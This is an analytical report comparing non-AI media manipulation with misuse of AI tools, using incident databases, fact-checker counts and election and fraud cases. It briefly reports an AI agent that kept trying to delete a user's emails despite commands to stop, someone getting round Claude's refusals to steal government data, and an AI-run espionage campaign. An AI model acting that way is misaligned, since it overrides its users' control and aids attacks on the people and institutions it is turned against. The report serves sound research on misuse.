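# Low-tech manipulation and frontier AI misuse compared in incident, election and fraud data

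## What counts as low-tech manipulation and what counts as frontier AI misuse

Media manipulation means making or presenting pictures, recordings and messages so that people believe something false. Most of its methods, such as putting a wrong caption under a real photograph, cutting a word out of a clip or posing as the bank on the phone, are older than artificial intelligence (AI). Cheap AI tools have added new ways of producing the same kinds of material. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to publish accounts of people misusing them for deception, fraud and hacking. Comparing the harm from the old methods with the harm from the new systems requires deciding what belongs in each category, and whether a fake involved AI is not a very useful test.

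A slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, is an example of low-tech manipulation. Pelosi spoke at a conference in Washington on 22 May 2019, and a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted about three minutes of the footage at reduced speed, so that she seemed to slur. By 24 May the clip had at least 2.4 million views and 47,000 shares, according to the PolitiFact fact-check *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* (Valverde, 2019). Forensic specialists compared it with C-SPAN's recording and found stretched audio and duplicated frames, though they cautioned that proving intent was harder. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press (2019) that "anybody can do this."

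In the autumn of 2026 the campaign of Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the US Senate in Texas, released an ad in which the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, appears to sit at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, 2026) reports that the voice and image seem real and the words draw on remarks Talarico did make, but the scene never happened. A notice 20 seconds in states that AI generated some of the video. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists a series of ads with no such notice from the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned spending group, that use AI-generated footage of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff receiving beauty treatments.

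### The tools

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from vast amounts of text and writes text or computer code in reply to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Image generators such as Midjourney and video generators such as Sora or Veo turn a written description into a picture or a clip. Voice generators read text aloud, and many can copy a person's voice from a recording, which is called voice cloning. Many tools for making harmful fakes are free or cheap, need no technical skill and can be used anonymously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

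Developers release these models as either closed or open-weight. Closed models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse requests or ban accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own machine, where they can bypass the developer's filters.

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, sets no threshold for size or computing power, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology. An ability that counts as frontier when one person misuses it can therefore be commonplace by the time someone else does.

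### Two meanings of "low-tech"

People use "low-tech" both for deception that involved no AI, as with the Pelosi clip, and for deception that involved AI that was easy to use. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024, and found that most exploited easily accessible AI capabilities and required minimal technical expertise. Critics of AI alarm can cite this as evidence that low-tech methods dominate, but only in the second sense. The study included only cases that involved generative AI, so it doesn't measure how much deception people carry out without it. The researchers also warn that press reports miss covert operations and pay less attention to less noticeable harm.

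Comparing low-tech manipulation with frontier AI misuse therefore involves two comparisons. The first is between deception with and without AI, and it measures how much of the harm involves AI at all. The second is between simple uses of AI and uses that depend on the newest models. AI's share of the harm can be high even when the newest models' share is low. For example, if free voice-cloning software took over phone fraud completely, all phone fraud would involve AI, but none of it would depend on the newest models.

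Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society. It refers to audiovisual manipulation made with cheaper, more accessible software or with none, such as using lookalikes, relabelling footage, and speeding or slowing a clip. They defined a deepfake as a video altered through machine learning to blend or generate human faces and bodies. The report places both on a spectrum and argues that successful deception has never needed advanced technology.

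However, one of their definitions rests on cost and access and the other on technique. This hardly mattered in 2019, because the technique was still fairly demanding, but it matters now. In November 2026 Lead Stories' *FAKE AOC Bare Feet On Desk Video Is AI Faceswap* (2026) traced a viral video of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to an older clip of an adult-content creator. Somebody had put the politician's face on the creator's body. The face swap used machine learning, but cheap and accessible software can now do this, so the video fits both of the 2019 definitions. It is better to separate the terms by whether someone used AI. A cheapfake is audio or video that someone has altered or mislabelled with ordinary tools and no AI. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video of a person or event that someone made or altered with AI, however easy the tool was to use.

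Earlier work also drew a line within AI misuse, based on the skill of the maker. In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tim Hwang separated crude deepfakes, which would become easier to make as the technology turned into a commodity, from tailored ones made by technically sophisticated actors. Hwang expected detection to largely contain the crude kind and the tailored kind to become the greater threat. The division that matters for AI laboratories is instead based on the ability of the model.

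### Three levels of misuse

Low-tech manipulation is deception carried out without AI, including cheapfakes and impersonation by phone or text. In an example from India, an editor needed only a few cuts to remove the word "not" from a clip of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would not win the 2024 election. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, cite the clip in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

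Simple AI use is deception that uses AI but could have been done about as well with older, cheap or freely downloadable tools. Before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined the perpetrator $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the calls played a fixed recording, so a hired impersonator could have made them about as easily. They also doubt the calls had much effect, since a listener would have to believe that the president was phoning in person to discourage voting.

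Frontier-dependent misuse relies on abilities that only the newest models have at the time. Concern about these models extends well beyond deception, so the example here is a break-in. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as an agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by itself using other software. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The company states that the attack relied on model abilities that had been missing or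 rudimentary a year before. It also reports that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. This is a developer's account of its own product, and Anthropic can observe only the use of Claude.

Separating simple from frontier-dependent AI use requires a judgement about whether an older tool could have done the job "about as well". The Talarico ad is simple AI use if a generator from a year or two earlier would have produced a clip that voters found equally convincing, and frontier-dependent otherwise. The classification also depends on when the use happens. The same spying campaign would count as simple AI use if it were repeated after downloadable models had caught up, even though it would be no less harmful.

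### Whose model it was

Whether a fake was made with a frontier product, meaning a model or app from a leading laboratory, is a separate question from whether it required abilities that only the newest models have. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) examined a clip of a roadside rescue that never took place. OpenAI's checking tool found a watermark, a hidden signal in the file, which showed that the video came from OpenAI's tools. But faking an animal rescue did not require abilities that only the newest models had. Counting every fake made with a frontier product as frontier-dependent overstates what the newest models add, while ignoring the maker misses cases in which a laboratory could have refused the request or traced the file.

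Some attacks use both frontier models and models that the hackers run themselves. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that combines the two. It compares widely used software before and after a security fix, infers the weakness and attacks it without human help. More often, outsiders don't know which models were used. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, had collected 289 reported cyberattacks with stated or suspected AI use by 17 November 2026, and the reports named the model in only 119 of them.

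### Units of harm

Researchers and agencies measure harm by cases, money, views or severity, and the choice can decide which kind of misuse looks more harmful. The Pelosi clip and the 2025 spying campaign each count as one case. The clip ranks far higher by views, because the spying campaign had no audience. Most people would rank the spying campaign higher by severity, because it involved the theft of private data from companies and government bodies. Neither has a published financial figure.

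Each unit of measurement has a weakness. Counting cases gives very unequal events the same weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions executives who transferred millions to fraudsters and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to a supposed relative, and each would count as one case. Counting losses corrects for that, but it leaves out non-financial harm such as humiliation and relies on reports from victims, who are often too embarrassed to come forward. Severity comes closest to what people care about, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a stolen password with a fake sexual image.

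Views measure exposure rather than harm. In September 2026 a TikTok account posted a video, labelled as AI-generated, in which Vice President JD Vance admits that "things are bad" and asks voters for a second chance. A few hours later a user posted it on X, saying it had 2 million likes on TikTok. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) concluded that it was apparently a spoof of something Vance really had said at a summit. If that figure is right, most of the likes may have come from people who enjoyed the joke. Content can also do grave harm without deceiving anyone. Sexual images of children, for example, do harm even when every viewer knows that AI made them.

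### AI share and marginal contribution

The AI share is the fraction of all recorded cases or losses in which someone reported that AI was involved. The same fraction can be calculated for spending. Solender reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads costing $137 million in the 2026 US midterm campaign up to 11 October. Dale Leal cites an estimate by the media-tracking firm AdImpact of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising. The AI share of spending is therefore roughly 1 percent, though the two figures come from different trackers, and money spent on an ad is not a measure of deception.

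The share of cases attributed to AI is only as reliable as the labelling of those cases. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the magazine WIRED had counted a video with a hired actor as an AI case. The hacking tracker lists AI use as confirmed in 146 of its 289 attacks, supported by strong evidence in 110 and only suspected in 33. Fakes that nobody recognises as AI-made lower the measured share by an unknown amount.

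Even an accurate share would not measure how much harm AI caused, because some of that harm would have happened anyway. A tool's marginal contribution is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred with the next-best tool. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines a similar concept, "marginal risk", as the additional risk from openly released models compared with older technologies, closed models or another reference point.

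Suppose phone scammers succeed 1,000 times in a year and collect $2,000 each time, for a total of $2 million. They use a cloned voice in 600 of those calls, so the AI share is 60 percent of both cases and losses. Suppose also that if they had made those 600 calls in their own voices, 570 of the victims would still have paid. Losses would then have been 970 × $2,000, or $1.94 million. The marginal contribution of voice cloning is therefore $60,000, or 3 percent of total losses.

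The result depends on the assumed number of calls. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the help that AI gives an attacker into a higher chance of success, a larger volume of attacks, and access to more valuable or better defended targets. The scam example so far includes only the first. If cloning software had also doubled the number of calls the scammers could make, then without it they would have reached 300 of the 600 people and, at the same rate, persuaded 285. The marginal contribution would rise to $630,000, while the AI share would still be 60 percent. Estimating the contribution from what a single fake would have cost without AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan do for election deepfakes, leaves out volume.

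The choice of baseline matters as much, and it differs between the two comparisons. The cybersecurity study uses attackers with little or no AI as its baseline, which suits a comparison of AI with no AI. For the newest models, the next-best tool is usually an older or downloadable model, so measuring them against no AI would credit them with help that free software already gives. Even in a frontier-dependent case, the marginal contribution may be small, because a state-sponsored group may have skilled hackers to fall back on. Anthropic argues that the work in the 2025 campaign would have taken a human team vast amounts of time. The AI's contribution there depends on how many of the thirty targets such a team would have reached without it, which nobody outside the group can say.

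## What AI incident databases record

Estimating how much harm comes from simple AI tools and how much from the newest models requires a list of cases. Three public collections provide one. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs the AI Incident Tracker. The three are not fully independent, because MIT's tracker re-sorts cases from the AI Incident Database and the other two draw mostly on news reports.

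### How a case gets in

The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms that AI systems have caused in real use. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one numbered incident. They also look for cases themselves, sometimes years after the event. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME that journalists cover only some of what happens and that only some of their coverage reaches the database (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

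The OECD's monitor uses software to find cases in news articles. It does not yet take submissions, although the organisation is preparing a way to do so. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, summary and harm categories, and checks whether the event duplicates an existing entry.

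The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,349 entries in late November 2026. This total is not a count of harmful events, because the monitor includes both incidents and hazards. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property or communities. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Of the first sixteen entries on the list, all dated 24 November, the software had labelled eight as hazards, including a protest in London against advanced AI and a Greek company's plan to open a defence subsidiary.

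The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's growth, about 10 and about 30 new entries a day. The higher one fits better, because the OECD's total had risen to about 19,438 by the time entries dated 27 November appeared. Some of that growth is duplication, because the software attaches new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

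MIT's tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how language-model programs built by the company Arcola AI process the reports on 1,600 cases and classify each case by type of risk, cause and severity.

The quality of this coding matters because MIT's figures are the ones people quote on malicious use. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative tested eight models against two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research, who coded ten incidents separately and then settled on joint answers. Several models matched the joint answers on the type of risk about as often as the reviewers had matched each other, but with ten incidents, one changed label moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points. The reviewers agreed only weakly on severity, scoring 0.31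 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so a model could agree with them as well as they agreed with each other and still be a poor guide to how bad an incident was.

### What the counts show

The quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 new incidents and describes impersonation for profit as the largest and most repetitive thread. Typically, a social media advert shows a politician, newsreader or celebrity appearing to endorse an investment, and leads victims to a site or chat where they transfer money.

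The same pattern continued through 2026. Atherton's summary for February to April lists 109 new incidents, and the largest group is 22 scams that used synthetic media. For May to July, Atherton counted 148 new incidents, of which 27 were scams, impersonation or fraud infrastructure and 25 were political influence operations. Scams made up roughly a fifth of new cases in both quarters. The July list stopped at Incident 1618, and AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page now includes an Incident 1783.

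MIT's figures look much higher because they are shares of malicious incidents alone. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 426 incidents, 35 percent of the total, to malicious actors. The programs placed 329 of these, or 77 percent, in a category called "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", which is roughly 27 percent of all incidents. A still earlier coding on the AI Incident Database's site put 193 of 283 malicious incidents, or 68 percent, in that category. The initiative's current overview gives no new count but still puts the "vast majority" of malicious cases there. Its timeline page reports that the category's share of all incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

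However, the category's definition also covers plagiarism, blackmail and the making of humiliating or sexual images, which hotlines and police count separately. The 329 therefore cannot be read as cases of people losing money to scammers.

The category also doesn't show how advanced the AI was. A free face-swapping app and a system that holds a live video call in someone else's likeness both belong under fraud. None of the five schemes MIT applies to each incident records which model capabilities the misuse required. The counts show that impersonation and fraud dominate recorded malicious use, but only the individual cases can show whether the newest models made a difference.

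### Two studies that coded cases by hand

Marchal and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org, examined individual cases, and their work is the usual source for the claim that most AI misuse is simple. They found cases using a keyword search and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. After they removed duplicates, two of them read the report on each of the 191 cases to identify the tactics and, where they could, the goal.

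Marchal and colleagues found that in nearly nine cases out of ten, people had exploited what the tools could do rather than attacked the tools themselves. Impersonation was the most common tactic, mainly with cloned voices and generated video. About 27 percent of cases aimed to influence public opinion, 21 percent to make money from products or content and 18 percent to defraud someone. Cyberattacks accounted for about 1 percent. The researchers found many attacks on AI models, but almost all were demonstrations by other researchers, and only two took place in the real world. They suggest that impersonation may appear so often because photographs and recordings of people are easy to find online, and because stories about fake people may attract more press.

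The collection behind these findings ended in March 2024, eighteen months before Anthropic detected the spying campaign. Later records contain more misuse of that type. Atherton's February to April summary lists five incidents of hostile or unauthorised use, including one in which someone reportedly got round Claude's refusals to help steal Mexican government data. The May to July summary has eleven incidents, about 7 percent of the total, in a broader group that combines cybersecurity with AI agents. Impersonation was still more common, while hacking grew from almost nothing to a small share. The later summaries don't assess how much expertise each case required, so they don't directly update the 2024 finding on that point.

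For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a second collection that people review by hand, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and resolved every disagreement. Where a report didn't show whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst plausible outcome, so their figures include some harms that may never have happened.

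Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 of the 499 incidents. Safety feature failures contributed to only 13, and prompts designed to make a model misbehave contributed to 19. An incident could have several causes, so these numbers overlap. When the tool used to make fake nude images was known, it ran on an openly released model such as Stable Diffusion.

The 13 cases are better taken as a minimum. A journalist who sees a finished fake usually can't tell whether its maker first had to get round a refusal, and Li and colleagues warn that the public record may underreport problems with safety features, partly because companies have little incentive to disclose them. This makes it less certain that most harm comes from tools that do what the user asked with no safeguard in the way, and that a laboratory's refusals are therefore largely irrelevant to the recorded cases.

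### Six incidents sorted by level

Classifying actual entries shows how far incident records can settle the question. The six below come from Atherton's May to July summary. They illustrate different problems and are not a representative sample, so the proportion in each category does not show how common it is.

| Incident | Tool in the title | Most likely level | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
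| 1479: image of a nonexistent homeless man supports false crime reports in Florida | ChatGPT | Simple AI use | Very little |
| 1505: a daughter's cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call in California | None | Simple AI use or low-tech manipulation | Whether the voice was a clone |
| 1532: deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, in a scam that took nearly $1 million | None | Simple AI use | Which tool, and how much the video mattered |
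| 1534: phishing sites for text-message scams | Gemini | Simple AI use | Whether the model raised the volume |
| 1580: covert campaigns by China-linked accounts on US AI policy | ChatGPT | Simple AI use | Whether the model raised the volume |
| 1578: ransomware attack on a company database | An unnamed language model | Unclear | Which model, and how much people did |

The image of the homeless man is the easiest case to classify. ChatGPT is a frontier product, but a photograph of any stranger would have supported the false report about as well. Phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords or card details, are much older than Gemini, and people ran covert political accounts long before ChatGPT. The newest models could still have mattered for the phishing sites and political accounts by letting a few people produce far more material, but a count of incidents doesn't measure that.

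The kidnapping call may not belong in the database. Criminals used the same trick before voice cloning existed, relying on frightened parents to mistake a stranger's screams for their own child's. Unless someone recorded the call, the only evidence for a clone is the mother's impression of the voice.

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The July 2026 attack is the only one of the six that might have depended on a frontier model. Deciding whether it did would require knowing which model was used, how much of the work it did, and whether a downloadable model could have done the same.

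Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the press implicates Meta but doesn't report which tools the scammers used to make it.

AI laboratories' own disclosures fill some of the gaps but skew the record in another way. Anthropic's spying case, Incident 1263, is in the database because Anthropic published it, and the phishing case rests on an allegation by Google. Misuse of closed models therefore reaches the database partly because developers choose to describe it, while a skilled group running its own model may leave no trace of which one it used. The reliance on disclosures makes leading laboratories' products too prominent among the cases with a known tool, and the missing traces hide some of the most capable misuse.

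If all eleven incidents in the cybersecurity and agent group were frontier-dependent, they would still be only 7 percent of the quarter's total. Some of them were accidents rather than misuse, such as the AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop. However, a few of the scams might count as frontier-dependent, since live video impersonation was difficult until recently. The 7 percent is a share of cases and does not reflect their severity.

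### Press, language and repeated campaigns

The press determines which harms become cases, and it covers some kinds more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, found that harms that are visible, socially alarming or easy for institutions to recognise are the most likely to surface. Slower harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a news event. Someone also has to notice a fake before it can become a case. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) reports that journalists and ordinary users, rather than detection software, identified most of the fake videos that fact-checkers documented.

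A growing count can also mean that more people are using AI, or that more reporters are writing about it. Atherton attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny. Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use would correct for growing use, but nobody measures the use of deepfake tools. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which analysed 296 deepfake incidents from 1,114 press reports, had to estimate use from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight software projects. Bookmarks give some indication of programmers' interest but little of how often scammers use an app.

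The OECD states that its monitor tracks media discourse. It notes that incidents and hazards have recently received more press attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks the share of coverage that each of 14 themes receives, so a theme can decline because reporters turned to other topics, even if the harm has not decreased.

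The languages searched also make a large difference to what the database contains. While preparing the May to July summary, Atherton noticed reports of fake media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents that quarter concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites in the previous quarter, and nine of the 22 scams in that quarter's summary come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Several of the nine date from 2023 or 2024. Atherton warns against treating the groups as measures of frequency. These results suggest that similar searches in other languages would add many more simple scams to the database and further lower the share of advanced misuse.

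The database can count one campaign several times and a large operation only once. The November to January summary has five separate incidents that involve fake versions of Elon Musk. A fraudulent investment scheme called Quantum AI appears in one incident with a deepfake of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest and in another, months later, with a deepfake of the Irish prime minister. If one network ran several of these, the database has counted it several times. Incident 1256 covers adverts that reportedly cost 5,000 Swedish investors 500 million kronor, and Incident 1486 covers a network of 15,500 web domains, while Incident 1566 covers one man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000. Showing how losses are distributed requires loss figures, such as those the FBI compiles from complaints.

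### Deception without AI

The most important limit of these databases is that they exist to record harm from AI, so a deception in which nobody suspects AI doesn't qualify. The AI share of their cases is therefore close to 100 percent by design, and coding the cases carefully can't turn that share into an estimate of how much deception involves AI.

Low-tech manipulation can still enter the database in two ways. Some entries probably involve no AI, because the editors rely on what victims, police and reporters believe. At least 14 of the 27 scam titles in the May to July summary apply "purported" or "purportedly" to the AI itself. Other entries count as AI harm because of how a deception spread rather than how someone made it. Incident 1268 concerns Meta's automated advertising systems, which reportedly brought in revenue from fraudulent adverts. It could cover an advert with a stolen photograph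 and a false promise, even if none of the content was generated. Neither group of entries provides a usable sample of low-tech manipulation.

In the earlier example of 1,000 successful phone scams, 600 of them with a cloned voice, the AI Incident Database could list at most the 600. Without the other 400, it couldn't be used to compare how often the two methods worked or how much each victim lost. If the scammers gave up voice cloning the next year and stole the same $2 million in their own voices, the number of incidents in the database for that year would fall to zero.

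## How much of what fact-checkers debunk is made with AI

Fact-checkers investigate false claims whether or not they were made with AI, so their archives, unlike AI incident databases, can be used to calculate the share that were. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, has tracked this share in its members' fact-checks since March 2023. Its members include the news agencies AFP and dpa, CORRECTIV in Germany and Maldita.es in Spain. Each month, EDMO sends them a questionnaire and counts the fact-checking articles they published, by topic and by whether the false content was created or altered with AI.

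The table gives the counts for the EU and Norway from October 2025 to September 2026, except August. The last column lists some of the subjects that EDMO linked to AI content each month.

| Month | Fact-checking articles | About AI content | AI share | Subjects of AI content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | Louvre theft, Hurricane Melissa |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% | Ukrainian soldiers surrendering |
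| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | Christmas markets, farmers' protests |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% | Venezuela, protests in Iran, US immigration agents |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% | Winter Olympics, Epstein files |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | War on Iran |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% | Artemis II Moon mission |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% | Ukraine, immigration |
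| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | Football World Cup |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% | Politicians, Pride month |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% | Ukraine, floods in Nepal and Tibet |

Over these eleven months, 2,650 of 16,874 articles, or 16 percent, concerned AI content. In the rest, the fact-checkers identified no AI in the falsehood.

The share was lower in July 2025, when The Portugal News (2025) put the number of AI cases at 152. That is 10 percent of the 1,483 articles counted in EDMO's *From Spain to Poland, disinformation on migrants overflows Europe in July* (2025). EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reports that October's 12 percent was a record, so no earlier month since March 2023 was higher. EDMO expected further growth, and the share rose in each of the next three months before the growth stopped.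 The share for September 2026 is slightly below that for December 2025.

### What the other 84 percent contains

Much of the remainder involves no media manipulation. In October 2025 fact-checkers in eight countries debunked a story that Hamburg had banned music lessons in its schools because Islam forbids music. A story like that can spread without a picture, as can a politician's false statement about pensions. Other articles deal with ordinary low-tech manipulation, such as footage of football fans in Poland and Spain that people shared in June 2026 as if it showed protests in Albania. EDMO doesn't separate the two kinds of article.

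Nearly all of EDMO's examples of AI content are images and videos, so AI's share of misleading pictures and videos must be higher than its 16 percent share of all fact-checking articles. If half of the articles concerned pictures or video, and all the AI cases fell in that half, AI's share of that half would be 31 percent.

AI-written text, on the other hand, is probably undercounted. A fake image may have a watermark or an extra finger, but a false news story looks much the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. In March 2026 Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, was publishing about 6,000 articles a month in Bulgarian. Some of these may be machine-written or machine-translated, and fact-checking their claims would normally not reveal it. The 16 percent is therefore best taken as the share of falsehoods with recognisable AI images, video or sound.

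Each article is also counted separately, even when several debunk the same claim. If eight organisations each debunk the Hamburg story, it adds eight to the total. A fake video that spreads across borders is likewise counted in the AI column once for each article that debunks it.

### Why the share moves

*AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) gives EDMO's reasons for the rise in late 2025. Emotional, realistic fakes about current events earn money through social media engagement and help extremists and hostile states polarise public debate. Organised campaigns, such as Russian war propaganda, had turned to AI because it produces convincing fakes quickly and cheaply. According to EDMO's *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025), numerous synthetic videos in November showed Ukrainian troops surrendering near Pokrovsk, where a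 Russian offensive was under way.

Much of this material is made to earn money. In October EDMO's members were finding "AI slop", mass-produced clips in which animals or passers-by rescue babies from danger. By January people were making political clips for the same reason. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports that Maldita.es uncovered a network of TikTok accounts that earned money from AI videos of protests in Iran and Venezuela and in support of Palestine. People who make such clips need a subject that many viewers are already following. January had several, and AI's share of what fact-checkers debunked reached 20 percent.

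A crisis doesn't always raise the AI share, however. In August 2026 a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, set off a wave of falsehoods about immigrants. In Italy immigration accounted for 28 of 104 fact-checking articles that month, up twenty percentage points, according to *La crisi di Ceuta porta la disinformazione sull'immigrazione a un nuovo record* (2026) by IDMO, EDMO's Italian branch. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) puts immigration at 14 percent of September's articles, down eight points, which implies about 22 percent across the EU and Norway in August. The AI share still dropped in August and recovered only in September.

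EDMO doesn't explain that drop. One possibility is that AI is most useful where no real picture exists. After an immigration agent killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis in January, users circulated an AI-generated face for the unidentified shooter. The Louvre theft in October led to a fake security-camera recording of the thieves. Old footage wouldn't have worked in either case. But there is plenty of genuine footage of crowds at borders from other years and places, and it only needs a false caption. These cases fit the explanation, but testing it would require counts of AI and non-AI fakes for each event, which the monthly totals don't contain.

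The number of fact-checkers also limits what the shares can show. The monthly total stayed between 1,253 and 1,722 articles, although the amount of falsehood in circulation surely varied by more than that. As with the OECD's shares of press coverage, the AI share can therefore rise without any increase in AI fakes, if fact-checkers devote more of their fairly fixed capacity to them.

### AI footage in the Iran war

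The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, 665 of the 1,690 fact-checking articles (39 percent) concerned the war, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). AI images and videos showed strikes on Tel Aviv, Iranian officials hiding in women's clothes, and an Israeli battalion surrendering to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. Some of the people who made them supported one side, and others wanted clicks.

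*Old conspiracies and new technologies* (Cesarini, 2026), by the chair of EDMO's executive board, describes a sharp rise in AI manipulation alongside the surge in war-related falsehoods. The number of fact-checking articles on AI content rose by 60 percent, from 211 to 338. But the total number of articles grew by 35 percent, so the AI share rose by only three points, back to its January level.

The March figures also set an upper limit on AI's share of the war articles. Fact-checkers published 338 articles on AI content across all subjects. Even if every one had concerned the war, the other 327 war articles, 49 percent, would have dealt with something else. The real share of non-AI articles was higher, because some of the AI content that month concerned other subjects, including the Hungarian election. If AI made up 14 percent of the articles on everything but the war, the rate for all subjects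 in April, about 190 war articles would have involved AI. That would be 29 percent, twice the usual rate but still well under half. The rest included old photographs that people passed off as destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh.

In March, a rumour spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died, and when Israel published videos of him, users dismissed the genuine footage as AI-generated. The story was one of the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month. EDMO calls this "reverse disinformation". It counts as low-tech manipulation because it requires no AI, only an audience that knows how good fakes have become. A count of AI-made content therefore misses this effect of AI.

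The other case involves false information that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gave users without anyone misusing it. When users asked about genuine footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, Grok told them it showed an attack in Pakistan or Afghanistan. It also misidentified images of a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon as a traditional festival in Spain.

### The closing of Sora

In April the AI share fell by six percentage points, to 14 percent. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests two possible reasons: April had no crises or events on the scale of those in the first three months of the year, and OpenAI had discontinued Sora, its video-generation app. Sora was a frontier product, and in February the Greek organisation FactReview had attributed videos of surrendering Ukrainian soldiers to it. If the closure caused the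 fall, this would be a rare case where the removal of one lab's tool shows how much that tool had contributed.

The first two months look consistent with that. The share fell again in May, to 11 percent, the lowest since before October 2025, according to EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026). The number of articles on AI content fell from 338 in March to 236 in April and 175 in May, while the number of other articles barely changed, so the share fell because there were fewer articles on AI content.

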